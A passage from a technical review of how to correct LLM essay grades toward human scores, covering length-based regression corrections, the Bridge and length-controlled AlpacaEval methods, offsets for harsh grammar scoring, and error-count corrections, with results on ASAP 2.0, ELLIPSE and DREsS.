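The reason is that least-squares predictions vary less than the human scores they are fitted to. If $s$ has a correlation of $r$ with the human scores, its standard deviation is only $r$ times theirs. Before rounding, its QWK is $2r^2/(1+r^2)$, which is 0.72 when $r$ is 0.75. Stretching $s$ to match the human spread raises QWK to 0.75. But the average squared error also rises, from $1-r^2$ to $2(1-r)$ times the variance of the human scores, a 14% increase at the same $r$. Tuning a correction for QWK can therefore improve the grades on the usual measure while slightly increasing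 their average squared error. A school that cares more about individual errors than about how many 5s and 6s it awards might prefer plain rounding.

### What the length coefficient means

It is tempting to read the 1.39 as the amount by which the models undervalue length. It isn't. With every variable measured in standard deviations, the coefficient on length in a regression of this kind is

$$\frac{r_{hL} - r_{mL}\,r_{hm}}{1 - r_{mL}^2},$$

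where the $r$'s are the correlations between human score $h$, model score $m$ and length $L$. For the noisy copy of the human scores described earlier, $r_{mL} = r_{hm} \times r_{hL}$. Putting in the ASAP 2.0 figures for the median model, 0.53 for $r_{hm}$ and 0.73 for $r_{hL}$, gives a length coefficient of 0.62 and a model coefficient of only 0.29. So even a noisy copy gets a large length bonus, because length is the better predictor of human scores. The length coefficient disappears only if the model's scores are perfect or length is unrelated to human scores.

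The coefficient can also be negative. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated 120 English learners writing to ask a professor for more time, and built a preference for long answers into the simulated LLM scores but not the human ones. The combined LLM score passed every usual test, with a QWK of 0.72 and an average almost identical to the human one. But a regression on length showed that the LLM score minus the human score rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. Length correlated at 0.56 with the LLM scores and 0.38 with the human scores, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88. By the formula above, the length coefficient would be −0.16, so the same procedure would take points off long answers.

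This is why a school can't reuse someone else's length bonus. For Llama 3.1 70B, a rule fitted to its scores on ELLIPSE would give a much smaller bonus than one fitted to its scores on ASAP 2.0, and might give a penalty. Rangel and Davalos recommend fitting the length term separately for each essay task when human scores are available.

### Richer models

Besides one score and a word count, a regression can include other inputs, such as a count of language errors. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) uses separate trait scores and other signals, along with their squares and products. The products let good organisation, for example, count for more in an essay that also has good ideas. Four traits alone would produce 14 terms. Since a small calibration set can't support that many free coefficients, the method uses ridge regression, which penalises large ones.

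It then converts the result to the human scale by rank. An essay whose value exceeds 90% of the values in the calibration set gets the score at the 90th percentile of the human scores. Rangel and Davalos first place their cut-points in essentially the same way, but they later tune them for QWK, a step this method omits.

Bridge is a more ambitious framework, which Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, designed for LLMs that judge other LLMs' answers. It treats a score as the visible result of a hidden continuous judgment. Let $z_h$ be the human judgment of a text and $z_m$ the model's. Bridge assumes that

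$$z_m = \beta z_h + \gamma x,$$

where $x$ is a feature of the text, such as its length, and $\gamma$ is how far that feature pushes the model away from human judgment. With several features, each has its own $\gamma$. Solving for the human judgment gives the correction:

$$z_h = \frac{z_m - \gamma x}{\beta}.$$

An ordered logistic model turns $z_h$ into scores. It has cut-points, like the rules above, but it gives a probability for every score instead of a single grade. The chance that the human score is $k$ or lower is

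$$P(h \le k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c_k - z_h)}}.$$

The remaining problem is to find $z_m$, since a model only prints a number. The researchers use the probability the model gives to each possible score. They either read these probabilities from the model directly or estimate them by asking it the same question 50 times and counting the answers. This avoids much of the trouble with whole-number scores, because it distinguishes a 3 that was nearly a 4 from a 3 that was nearly a 2. However, a model that reasons before scoring must grade every text dozens of times.

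In an invented pass-or-fail example, the model gives an essay a 90% chance of passing, so $z_m = \ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. $\beta$ is 2, which means the model is overconfident, $\gamma$ is −0.5 per standard deviation of length, and the cut-point is 0. For an essay of average length, $z_h$ is 1.10 and the corrected chance of a human pass is 75%. The corrected chance is 79% for an essay one standard deviation longer than average and 70% for an essay one standard deviation shorter.

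Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge on six LLM judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used one dataset of 2,780 chatbot answers that people had rated on a five-level scale, and another of 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. With 20 to 320 human labels, Bridge predicted human ratings correctly more often than the raw judges did on both datasets, and its probabilities were closer to what people chose. Putting up to 80 human-rated examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt helped only slightly by comparison.

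Most of this gain came from the cut-points and $\beta$ alone. Adding length and the other features brought a further but smaller improvement. On ASAP 2.0, by contrast, adding length to the model scores made a large difference to agreement, probably because length predicts human scores unusually well on that dataset.

### Do LLM judges like long answers or short ones?

Maia Polo and colleagues also used Bridge to find which features are associated with differences between LLM and human judgements. The coefficient for length was negative for all six LLM judges on both datasets, from −0.39 to −0.83 on the rated answers and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. They conclude that LLM judges favour brevity more than humans do. The results on ASAP 2.0 are in the same direction.

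Bridge's equation has no noise term. If a judge's hidden score is partly noise, any feature that people value will help predict the human rating, and the model will fit a negative $\gamma$ for it, just as the regression on essays gives a length bonus to a grader that has no bias about length. Bridge did recover a planted bias in a test, but GPT-4o-mini played both the judge and the humans, so there was little of the disagreement that would cause this problem. The negative coefficients are good evidence that adding credit for length would improve predictions of human ratings, but weaker evidence that the judges undervalue length.

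Earlier chatbot researchers had worried about the opposite problem, verbosity bias, in which an LLM judge prefers longer answers. In the AlpacaEval test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the chatbot wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length could change this score. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

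Their remedy was to predict the judge's choices from three things: which chatbot wrote the answer, how much longer the answer was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{chatbot} + \phi \cdot \text{length difference} + \text{instruction}\big).$$

The equation uses a function of the length difference that levels off, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. After fitting the equation, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. The result estimates how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

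This narrowed the range for the baseline model from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Chatbots that wrote short answers gained most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The ranking of chatbots also moved closer to the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 chatbots that improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

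Both findings can be true. A judge may prefer long answers, but less strongly than people do, in which case it has a verbosity bias when considered alone and a brevity bias relative to humans. This doesn't explain why removing length brought the ranking closer to human votes. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that they analyzed individual answers, whereas Dubois and colleagues compared whole chatbots. Developers may also have tuned some chatbots to write at length because the judge favored long answers. Length would then be a poor guide to which chatbot people prefer, even if it were still a fair guide to which of two answers they prefer.

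### Adding length or taking it out

The essay correction and the AlpacaEval correction both contain a length term, but they use it in opposite ways. The closest parallel to essay grading is in an appendix to *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, where Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025) adjust an LLM judge's scores from 1 to 5 for generated texts. Next to the essay regression, their approach looks like this:

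$$\text{adding length:} \quad h \approx b_0 + b_1\,m + b_2 \ln w, \qquad \text{grade from } b_0 + b_1\,m + b_2 \ln w$$

$$\text{removing length:} \quad m \approx a_0 + \text{source} + a_1 w, \qquad \text{grade from } m - a_1 w$$

The first equation predicts the human score $h$ and keeps the length term. The second predicts the judge's score $m$ from the text's length and source (the generation method and model that produced it), then sets the length term to zero. It needs no human scores, so it can't show whether people also value length.

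The second approach also depends on having many texts from each source. AlpacaEval has 805 answers from every chatbot, so the effect of length can be estimated separately from a chatbot's general quality by comparing its longer answers with its shorter ones. A class usually has only one essay from each student. If better writers also write more, a regression of model scores on length will attribute part of their skill to length, and the correction will remove it.

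Maia Polo and colleagues warn that removing a feature that both people and LLMs value can widen the gap between their scores. In ASAP 2.0, the median model's scores already rose by 1.30 points less than the human scores from the shortest fifth of essays to the longest. Removing length completely from the model's scores would reduce their rise to roughly zero and increase the shortfall to about 2.19 points. The 610-word essay that human raters scored 5 would fall below the 3 that the models gave it, whereas the regression raised it to 4.

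## How much closer to human scores does a length correction bring the grades?

On ASAP 2.0, a length correction raises open-weight models' agreement with human scores from well below the level of agreement between human raters to about that level. Rangel and Davalos ran the most direct test, using their regression on model scores and word count. Most of the gain came from the word count, and a rule that used only length beat every uncorrected open-weight model. On essays by learners of English, where human scores follow length less closely, the same correction would probably help much less.

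### Results on ASAP 2.0

Rangel and Davalos split their 1,000 essays at random into a calibration set, on which they fitted each rule, and a test set, on which they measured QWK. They repeated this 40 times for each calibration set size. "Three models" again means the average score of the three models that did best on the calibration set.

| Method | 25 essays | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
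| Best model, uncorrected | 0.540 | 0.564 | 0.575 | 0.588 | 0.590 |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.496 | 0.522 | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.601 |
| Three models with cut-points | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.621 | 0.639 | 0.643 |
| Length alone with cut-points | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.706 |
| Three models plus length, with cut-points | 0.716 | 0.742 | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.771 |

The full correction reaches a QWK above the conventional threshold of 0.70 with 25 human-scored essays, and above the published human agreement of 0.745 with 100. With 400, 95% of the splits gave a QWK between 0.747 and 0.798. All the splits reuse the same 1,000 essays, so we can't infer much from this range about how well the correction would work on another school's essays.

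The first row rises even though its scores are unadjusted, because a larger calibration set makes it easier to identify the best of the 18 models. GLM-5.2 had the highest QWK on the full sample (0.604), but with only 25 essays a weaker model can easily look best. A school hoping for 0.716 from 25 essays would therefore also have to run all 18 models on them, as the researchers did.

Passing 0.745 doesn't mean the corrected grades are better than a second rater's. A second rater's quirks lower their agreement with the first. A rule fitted to many scores mostly reproduces what raters have in common, so it can match a published score more closely than another person would. Fine-tuned models reach even higher QWK values on this dataset, 0.78 to 0.80 in work that Rangel and Davalos cite.

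### Extreme scores and large errors

The next table shows what happened to the strongest and weakest essays when the calibration set had 100 essays.

| Method | Human 5s and 6s that got a 5 or 6 | Human 1s that got a 1 | Errors of two points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncorrected | 9% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Best model with cut-points | 53% | 54% | 19.6% |
| Three models with cut-points | 49% | 52% | 10.2% |
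| Length alone with cut-points | 58% | 35% | 6.1% |
| Three models plus length, with cut-points | 71% | 45% | 3.2% |

Cut-points without length spread the models' grades across the whole scale, but they also make large errors more common. With one model, the rate of large errors triples. Adding length brings that rate down to about half of what it was without any correction. The full correction still misses more than half of the essays that human raters scored 1, slightly more than cut-points alone miss.

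The full correction also gives some extreme scores wrongly. It gave a 1, 5 or 6 to 18% of essays, against 15% for the human raters. In the whole sample, 7.2% of essays had a human score of 5 or 6 and 7.9% had a 1, so the extreme scores it got right cover about 0.71 × 7.2 + 0.45 × 7.9 = 8.7% of essays, or about half of the extreme scores it gave. The uncorrected model gave extreme scores to only 3% of essays, but by the same arithmetic roughly three-quarters of them were right. The correction therefore finds many more of the best and worst essays, but each 5 or 1 it gives is less reliable. Most of the wrong ones are only a point off, since errors of two points or more are rare.

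### How much comes from the scale and how much from length

With 100 essays, QWK rises by 0.183 from the best uncorrected model to the full correction. Averaging three models and adding cut-points accounts for 0.046 of this, and then adding length accounts for the other 0.137. Length matters more in either order, but the exact split depends on which is added first. Length alone gives a QWK of 0.688, and adding the models raises it by 0.070.

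Repairing the scale explains only part of the 0.046. Applying cut-points to the best single model lowered its QWK from 0.575 to 0.538. Taking the median of the three best models' scores, without cut-points, gave a QWK of 0.594 on the full sample, slightly below GLM-5.2 alone. Combining models and applying cut-points seem to help only when done together, probably because an average gives the cut-points more distinct values to separate.

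Rescaling alone had similar limits in another study. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three commercial models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities on the usual percentage scale. They estimated corrections on a fifth of the assignments and tested them on the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6, adding 3.9 marks to every score raised QWK from 0.393 to 0.459 and reduced the average error from 7.39 to 6.71 marks. Also stretching the scores to match the human spread raised QWK further, to 0.491, but increased the average error to 7.58 marks. This was worse than with no correction, because stretching enlarges the model's mistakes along with its correct distinctions.

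In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 ways of mapping model scores to human ones on chatbot answers, summaries and conversations. Fourteen were a statistically significant improvement over the raw scores, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after mapping. Rank correlation can't change under rules that, like cut-points, can't reorder scores.

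Rescaling a model's scores can raise QWK only as far as their correlation with human scores. This limit bears on Rangel and Davalos's main conclusion, that LLM scoring without examples is "limited by calibration, not model capacity". The median open-weight model had a QWK of 0.481 and a rank correlation of 0.53, so perfect rescaling would gain about 0.05, roughly a fifth of the distance to the human agreement of 0.745. The three best models did better, but even with cut-points and 400 human-scored essays they were still 0.10 short of human agreement.

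The conclusion is fair if calibration means any use of a few human-scored essays, since 100 essays and a word count did close the gap. But it is wrong if calibration means putting the model's judgments on the right scale, because the models rank essays very differently from the raters and the word count supplies much of the ranking information they lack.

Asking the model better questions can also bring its grades closer to human scores. The method in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* turns the rubric into a fixed checklist. The model marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and must cite evidence from the essay. A regression fitted on 200 human-scored essays, without word count as an explicit input, then converts the results into a grade. On ASAP 2.0, this raised GPT-4o's QWK from 0.443 to 0.712 and that of the small Llama 3.1 8B from 0.197 to 0.683.

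The lower figures come from asking for a score without any correction, so comparing against them exaggerates what the checklist adds. The paper does report control tests in which correction alone failed to explain the gain. Longer essays also have more chances to satisfy a checklist, so part of the improvement may still come from length. With 200 human-scored essays, Rangel and Davalos's length-only rule reached 0.697 on their sample, about as good as the checklist.

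### Essay tasks the correction has not seen

Teachers can't always score a new batch of essays for every assignment. To see whether a correction carries over to a new task, Rangel and Davalos fitted it on six of the seven essay tasks in ASAP 2.0 and tested it on the seventh, repeating this until each task had been the test task. The third column of the table shows how closely human scores followed length.

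| Task left out | Median words | Human score with length | Best model, uncorrected | Length alone | Three models plus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral College | 370 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Facial action coding | 352 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Driverless cars | 380 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Exploring Venus | 317 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Face on Mars | 333 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
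| Seagoing Cowboys | 296 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Car-free cities | 436 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mean | | | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The correction raised QWK on six of the seven tasks, and QWK reached 0.70 on five. On "Car-free cities", the correction lowered QWK from 0.70 to 0.63.

The essays on car-free cities were the longest in the sample, but human raters gave them an average of 2.92, almost exactly the average for all essays. A length bonus learned from the other tasks would still give them extra credit. With the coefficients from Rangel and Davalos's published example, an essay of 436 words gets 0.35 more than one of 340 words, the median for the whole sample. The range of values that earns a 3 is only 0.91 wide, so a bonus of this size would push many essays up a grade. Human scores were also less closely related to length on this task than on most of the others, so a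 length bonus had less room to improve agreement with the raters. The uncorrected model already agreed with them unusually well, so agreement also had further to fall.

"Seagoing Cowboys" had the weakest link between length and human scores, and the correction added less there than on the five tasks where it reached 0.70. A school could check for this problem before using a correction developed on other essays. If its own essays are much longer or shorter than the ones used to develop it, the school shouldn't trust the bonus until somebody has scored a few of them.

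Rangel and Davalos advise fitting the correction separately for each task, which sounds sensible. Their main test drew its calibration essays from all seven tasks together, so it doesn't show how well 25 essays from a single task would work.

### Length and other counted features in earlier work

Essay length also agrees with human scores better than small models do on the original ASAP essays. Nguyen and colleagues applied min-max rescaling to essay length instead of model scores. Averaged over all eight tasks, this baseline had a QWK of 0.523, compared with 0.388 for the best of their small models and 0.769 between the two human raters.

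The baseline needed no human scores, so a version fitted to them would probably do better. But it had the advantage of using the shortest and longest essays in the test batch. The model's 0.388 has the same advantage, but the researchers tried a fixed minimum and maximum from separate essays only for the models.

Earlier work also combined an LLM's score with counted features. In *Exploring the Potential of Using an AI Language Model*, Mizumoto and Eguchi (2023) had a version of GPT-3 score the 12,100 essays in TOEFL11. Corsi and colleagues quote a QWK of 0.39 for the model alone and 0.62 with linguistic features added. Those features covered vocabulary, syntax and cohesion, so the gain can't be attributed to length.

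A later study of the same combination, *ChatGPT vs. Machine Learning* (Kim, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), found that adding GPT-3.5's scores to more than 260 text features made no meaningful difference on either of two datasets. The datasets were 2,687 essays by pupils in grades 4 to 7 on whether schools should use iPads, and about 1,800 ASAP essays on censorship in libraries. On the iPad essays, conventional machine-learning models trained on the text features explained 71–73% of the variance in human scores, while GPT-3.5 explained at most 39%, even after fine-tuning. About 130 human-scored iPad essays were enough for the feature models to overtake GPT-3.5.

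In Rangel and Davalos's test, by contrast, adding three newer models' scores to length improved the result by 0.070. Newer models may be better judges, but the baseline there also used only one feature. It is unknown whether their scores would add as much to 260 features.

One can also give the counts to the model before it grades. Hou, Ciuba and Li (2025), in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features*, put ten counts in the prompt, including words, sentences, characters and unique words, and told the model that higher values usually go with higher grades. On ASAP, this raised the average QWK of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 0.454 to 0.492. The gain was large on the letters about computers (0.254 to 0.423), but agreement fell slightly on three of the eight tasks. GPT-4's average fell from 0.499 to 0.488. The prompt doesn't specify how much each count should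 matter, whereas a regression estimates this from human scores.

### Datasets where length matters less

Three correlations are enough to estimate what a length term could add on another dataset. Let $r_{hm}$ be the correlation between human and model scores, $r_{hL}$ between human scores and length, and $r_{mL}$ between model scores and length. The best weighted sum of model score and length then has a correlation of $R$ with the human scores, where

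$$R^2 = \frac{r_{hm}^2 + r_{hL}^2 - 2\,r_{hm}\,r_{hL}\,r_{mL}}{1 - r_{mL}^2}.$$

$R$ is also the highest QWK that the weighted sum could reach after perfect rescaling. Real results should be somewhat lower, because rounding to whole-number grades loses information and a small calibration set gives imprecise coefficients. For example, length alone has a correlation of 0.73 with human scores on ASAP 2.0, but Rangel and Davalos's length-only rule reached a QWK of at most 0.706.

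The table shows the formula's results for Llama 3.1 70B, using correlations from Kucia and colleagues. The ranges cover the separate traits on the two learner datasets.

| Dataset | Model with human | Length with human | Model with length | Model and length together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| DREsS | 0.42–0.56 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.02–0.06 |
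| ELLIPSE | 0.44–0.59 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.44–0.59 | under 0.01 |

With the same model, the expected gain is large on ASAP 2.0, small on DREsS and practically zero on ELLIPSE. These are estimates from rounded correlations, not results from a fitted correction. But they suggest that the jump to human-level agreement depends heavily on how the ASAP 2.0 raters scored. A school can check which of these datasets its own grading resembles by correlating essay length with its teachers' grades, which requires no LLM.

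Correcting for length can also help when models overvalue it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which studies LLM judges of other systems' responses, found that including response length in the calibration made the rankings of those systems more accurate. The paper attributes this to verbosity bias, the opposite of the problem on ASAP 2.0.

### Do stronger models still need the correction?

Rangel and Davalos also ran four of Anthropic's models on the first 50 essays of their sample, without any correction.

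| | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 | MiniMax-M2.7 (best open-weight model on these essays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWK on 50 essays | 0.748 | 0.734 | 0.613 | 0.511 | 0.610 |
| 95% interval | 0.59–0.85 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.41–0.75 | 0.28–0.68 | 0.42–0.76 |

Two of the four were close to human agreement without a calibration set or a word count. Their intervals are so wide that the true value for either could be below 0.70, and they overlap with those of the best open-weight models.

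Still, the result counts against Rangel and Davalos's view that model capacity isn't the limit. QWK can't exceed the correlation, so Fable 5.1's scores on these 50 essays had a correlation of at least 0.748 with the human scores, far above the median open-weight model's 0.53 on the full sample. Rangel and Davalos based their view partly on model size and release date. Larger open-weight models did not reliably agree better with human raters, and GLM-5.3 (0.499) did worse than GLM-5.2 (0.604). But the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how well a model judges essays.

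The length correction wasn't applied to the Claude models, so its effect on them has to be estimated. By the formula above, the median open-weight model's correlation with human scores rises from 0.53 to 0.77. For a model that starts at 0.75, the gain depends on how closely its scores already follow length. If they are a noisy copy of the published human scores, adding length would raise the correlation to about 0.84. If they reflect only the judgment that raters share, and the reliability of the human scores is 0.745, it would rise to about 0.80. A strong model would gain perhaps 0.05 to 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the median open-weight model. If Fable 5.1's result holds up on more essays, a school using it could meet the 0.70 convention without a length correction.

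Good agreement on ASAP 2.0 doesn't guarantee good agreement elsewhere, though. Corsi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were among the strongest models their data rules allowed in March 2026. The models' QWK ranged from 0.48 to 0.61 on the Cambridge assignments but only from 0.28 to 0.33 on those from Manchester Metropolitan University. A length correction could hardly have raised these figures much, because length explained little of the human marks. The researchers measured 33 features of the writing, including word count, and condensed them into six. Those six and the student's university together explained only 11% of the variance in human marks, whereas length alone explains about half of the variance on ASAP 2.0.

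## Can a correction for spelling and grammar errors do the same?

When a model scores grammar separately, adding a constant to that score should help, because some models grade grammar so harshly that this would remove much of the disagreement. But the constant is the same however many errors an essay contains. Nobody appears to have published a test of a correction based on the number of errors, and the nearest evidence suggests that it would add much less than correcting for length did on ASAP 2.0.

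### When grammar has its own score

Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B scored the grammar of ELLIPSE essays an average of 1.04 points below the human scores on a five-point scale. The gap was 1.05 points for conventions, which include spelling and punctuation, but only 0.12 for cohesion, which doesn't concern surface language.

The table shows the most relevant traits from their experiments. Spread means standard deviation. The last column is calculated from their averages; they did not report it. The ASAP 2.0 row comes from the prompt with the full rubric, and the other rows come from the short prompt that only names the traits.

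| Dataset and trait | Human spread | Model spread | Average signed error | QWK | QWK after an offset (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE, grammar | 0.69 | 0.54 | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| ELLIPSE, conventions | 0.67 | 0.60 | −1.05 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| ELLIPSE, phraseology | 0.66 | 0.49 | −0.74 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| ELLIPSE, vocabulary | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.55 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| ELLIPSE, syntax | 0.66 | 0.56 | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
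| ELLIPSE, cohesion | 0.66 | 0.56 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| DREsS, language | 0.79 | 0.72 | −0.50 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| DREsS, content | 0.99 | 0.70 | +0.18 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| ASAP 2.0, whole essay | 1.01 | 0.91 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The calculation uses the covariance form of QWK. For grammar, multiplying the reported QWK by the bottom of the fraction gives the top:

$$2\,\text{cov}(m,h) = 0.203 \times (0.54^2 + 0.69^2 + 1.04^2) = 0.375.$$

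An offset of 1.04 removes the last term from the bottom and changes nothing else:

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{0.375}{0.54^2 + 0.69^2} = 0.49.$$

This ignores the top of the scale, where a 4.5 can't rise by a full point, and rounding to half points. Rounding should have little effect here, since an offset of 1.04 becomes 1.0.

The average harshness alone accounts for more than half of the original fraction's denominator. The grammar scores' correlation with the human scores works out at 0.50, higher than for vocabulary, even though their QWK is only 0.20. That correlation also limits any further gain. Stretching the scores after the offset would add only about 0.01 to QWK, leaving it far below 0.70.

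On ASAP 2.0, where the model gave one score for the whole essay, its average error was only −0.05. The same calculation raises QWK from 0.601 to 0.602, and rounding the corrected scores to whole numbers would remove that gain.

### How many essays reveal the harshness?

Kucia and colleagues also measured how many human-scored essays it takes to detect that a model is too harsh or too lenient. They started with five essays and drew 10,000 random samples from them, with replacement. They calculated the average signed error in each sample and checked whether the middle 95% of these averages included zero. If it did, they added five more essays and repeated the test.

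For Llama 3.1 70B on grammar and conventions, five essays were enough to detect bias with either prompt. For content on DREsS, detecting it with the short prompt took 95 essays in one part of the dataset and 100 in the other. With the full rubric, it took 340 in one part, and the other showed no clear bias even with all 6,508 essays. The model's average error on content was close to zero, so there was little bias to detect.

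Detecting harshness is easier than measuring it. The grammar figures imply that the signed error has a standard deviation of about 0.63 across essays. An estimate of the average gap from five random essays would therefore be accurate only to within about half a point, and one from 25 to within about a quarter of a point. A rough offset still gives most of the benefit. Allowing for this uncertainty, the expected QWK for grammar is about 0.44 with five essays and 0.48 with 25.

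Kucia and colleagues recommended offsets but didn't test them. Sunkavalli (2026) tested them in *LLM Judges as Raters*, but on total scores rather than grammar scores. Twelve models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national ENEM exam, which are scored on five traits for a total of 0 to 1,000. The models' average errors ranged from 30 points too lenient to 189 too harsh. Without correction, the root mean squared error (a typical error that gives large misses extra weight) averaged 191 points across the models on essays not used to set the offset. It fell to 167 with an offset based on 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

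The first ten essays produced most of the gain, but much of the error remained. Sunkavalli also found that as essays got better, the models became harsher relative to human raters on two of four ASAP tasks and more lenient on another. A constant correction that suits the average essay can therefore be wrong for the strongest and weakest ones.

An offset is also specific to one model and one prompt. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. In Kucia and colleagues' experiments, changing from the short prompt to the full rubric moved the average error on ELLIPSE cohesion from −0.12 to −0.55. A school that changes its model or prompt needs to estimate the offset again.

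### Giving points back for each error

The suggestion from Mathew and colleagues goes further, because it would adjust each essay for its own minor errors. One could write such a rule in the same form as the length correction:

$$s = b_0 + b_1\,m + b_2\,e,$$

where $m$ is the model's score and $e$ is the number of errors per 100 words. If the model penalises errors too heavily, one might expect $b_2$ to be positive, so that an essay with more errors gets more points back.

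That expectation is often wrong, for the same reason that the length coefficient doesn't measure how far a model undervalues length. The sign of $b_2$ is the sign of

$$r_{he} - r_{me}\,r_{hm},$$

where the $r$'s are the correlations between human score, model score and error rate. Suppose the error rate has a correlation of −0.5 with human grammar scores and −0.6 with the model's. The model's scores then follow errors more closely than the human scores do. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.50, as on ELLIPSE grammar, the result is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. The best-fitting rule would take off *more* points for errors, while the constant $b_0$ dealt with the average harshness.

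The model's scores are noisy, and their correlation with the human scores is 0.50. Giving points back for spelling and grammar errors therefore improves the prediction only if the human scores correlate with errors less than half as strongly as the model's scores do.

GPT-3.5's grades for the ASAP letters about computers meet that condition, since Kundu and Barbosa found that spelling errors correlated slightly positively with people's grades and slightly negatively with GPT-3.5's. By the formula used earlier for length, a rule that added points for spelling errors would raise GPT-3.5's correlation with the first human rater from 0.23 to about 0.27. Correcting for length instead would raise it to about 0.74. For Llama 2, correcting for spelling errors would raise the correlation only from 0.59 to 0.60.

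Such a rule would also reward writers for misspelling words, which no sensible teacher would want. The human raters probably weren't rewarding errors, since the error counts were totals, which rise with essay length.

A correction that uses only a holistic score and an error count also can't account for differences in how much the errors lowered each essay's score. For example, two essays of the same length might each have ten errors and a model score of 3. Without the errors, the model would have given the first a 4 but the second still a 3. If human raters ignore the errors, the first essay should gain a point and the second should gain nothing, but the correction must change both scores by the same amount.

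Having the model also grade a corrected copy of each essay would show how much it took off for spelling and grammar errors. But this requires a reliable way to correct the errors and doubles the grading work, and it doesn't show how much the human raters took off for them.

Separate trait scores help, but they aren't fully independent if the model gives them all in one answer. A good or bad general impression can then affect every score, which researchers call a halo effect. Sunkavalli tested six cheaper models and found that asking for each trait score in a separate request roughly halved a measure of this effect.

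### What should the rule count?

A total error count and an error rate can rank essays in opposite orders. A 100-word essay with five errors has fewer errors than a 400-word essay with ten, but twice as many per 100 words.

A rule that uses the total number of errors is partly a length correction. Suppose every student makes two errors per 100 words and the rule adds back 0.1 points per error. A 200-word essay gains 0.4 points and a 600-word essay gains 1.2, although both students write equally accurately. On a dataset like ASAP 2.0, such a rule could raise agreement with human scores without correcting how the model treats errors. Including both length and error rate in the equation would separate their effects much better.

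However, error rates are unreliable for short essays. If errors occur at random at a rate of two per 100 words, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 1.6 errors per 100 words in an 80-word essay, against 0.7 in a 400-word essay. The error rate is therefore least certain for the short, thin essays that models tend to overrate.

The count also depends on the checker. Mathew and colleagues used LanguageTool, which flags style and capitalisation as well as spelling, grammar and punctuation. They didn't report how often its flags were wrong. A checker may flag a correctly spelled surname or technical term, and it may miss "their" where the student meant "there". It may also flag ASAP's anonymisation codes, so a story with many named characters could appear to have many mistakes.

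False alarms that occur at a steady rate do little harm if the rule uses errors per 100 words, because the rule's constant can offset them. If the rule uses total errors, they give longer essays another bonus. False alarms on unfamiliar names or non-native phrasing would affect some students more than others.

Even a perfect checker might not count errors the way a rater does. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for Estonia's national essay exams. Raters must distinguish accidental typos from real errors in word forms and count repeated mistakes of the same type only once. If a student misspells one word six times, a rater would count one mistake, while an ordinary checker would report six.

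### The nearest evidence

Rangel and Davalos tested a correction for length but not one for errors. Other researchers have used error counts to predict human scores, or have given marked-up errors to a scoring model, but neither method corrects an LLM's grade.

In *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, Ormerod (2025) tested whether marking errors in an essay helps a model score it. The essays came from PERSUADE, which contains 25,996 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12 and which ASAP 2.0 extends. One program corrected each essay, and another compared the two versions and labelled each difference as a spelling error, a grammar error, or a punctuation or related error. Ormerod inserted these labels into the text and trained a scoring model on 15,594 human-scored essays. Other versions of the model got labels for parts of the argument,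 such as claims and evidence, or both kinds of label.

| Text given to the scoring model | Average QWK over ten training runs |
|---|---|
| Essay only | 0.860 |
| Essay with errors marked | 0.858 |
| Essay with parts of the argument marked | 0.868 |
| Essay with both marked | 0.866 |

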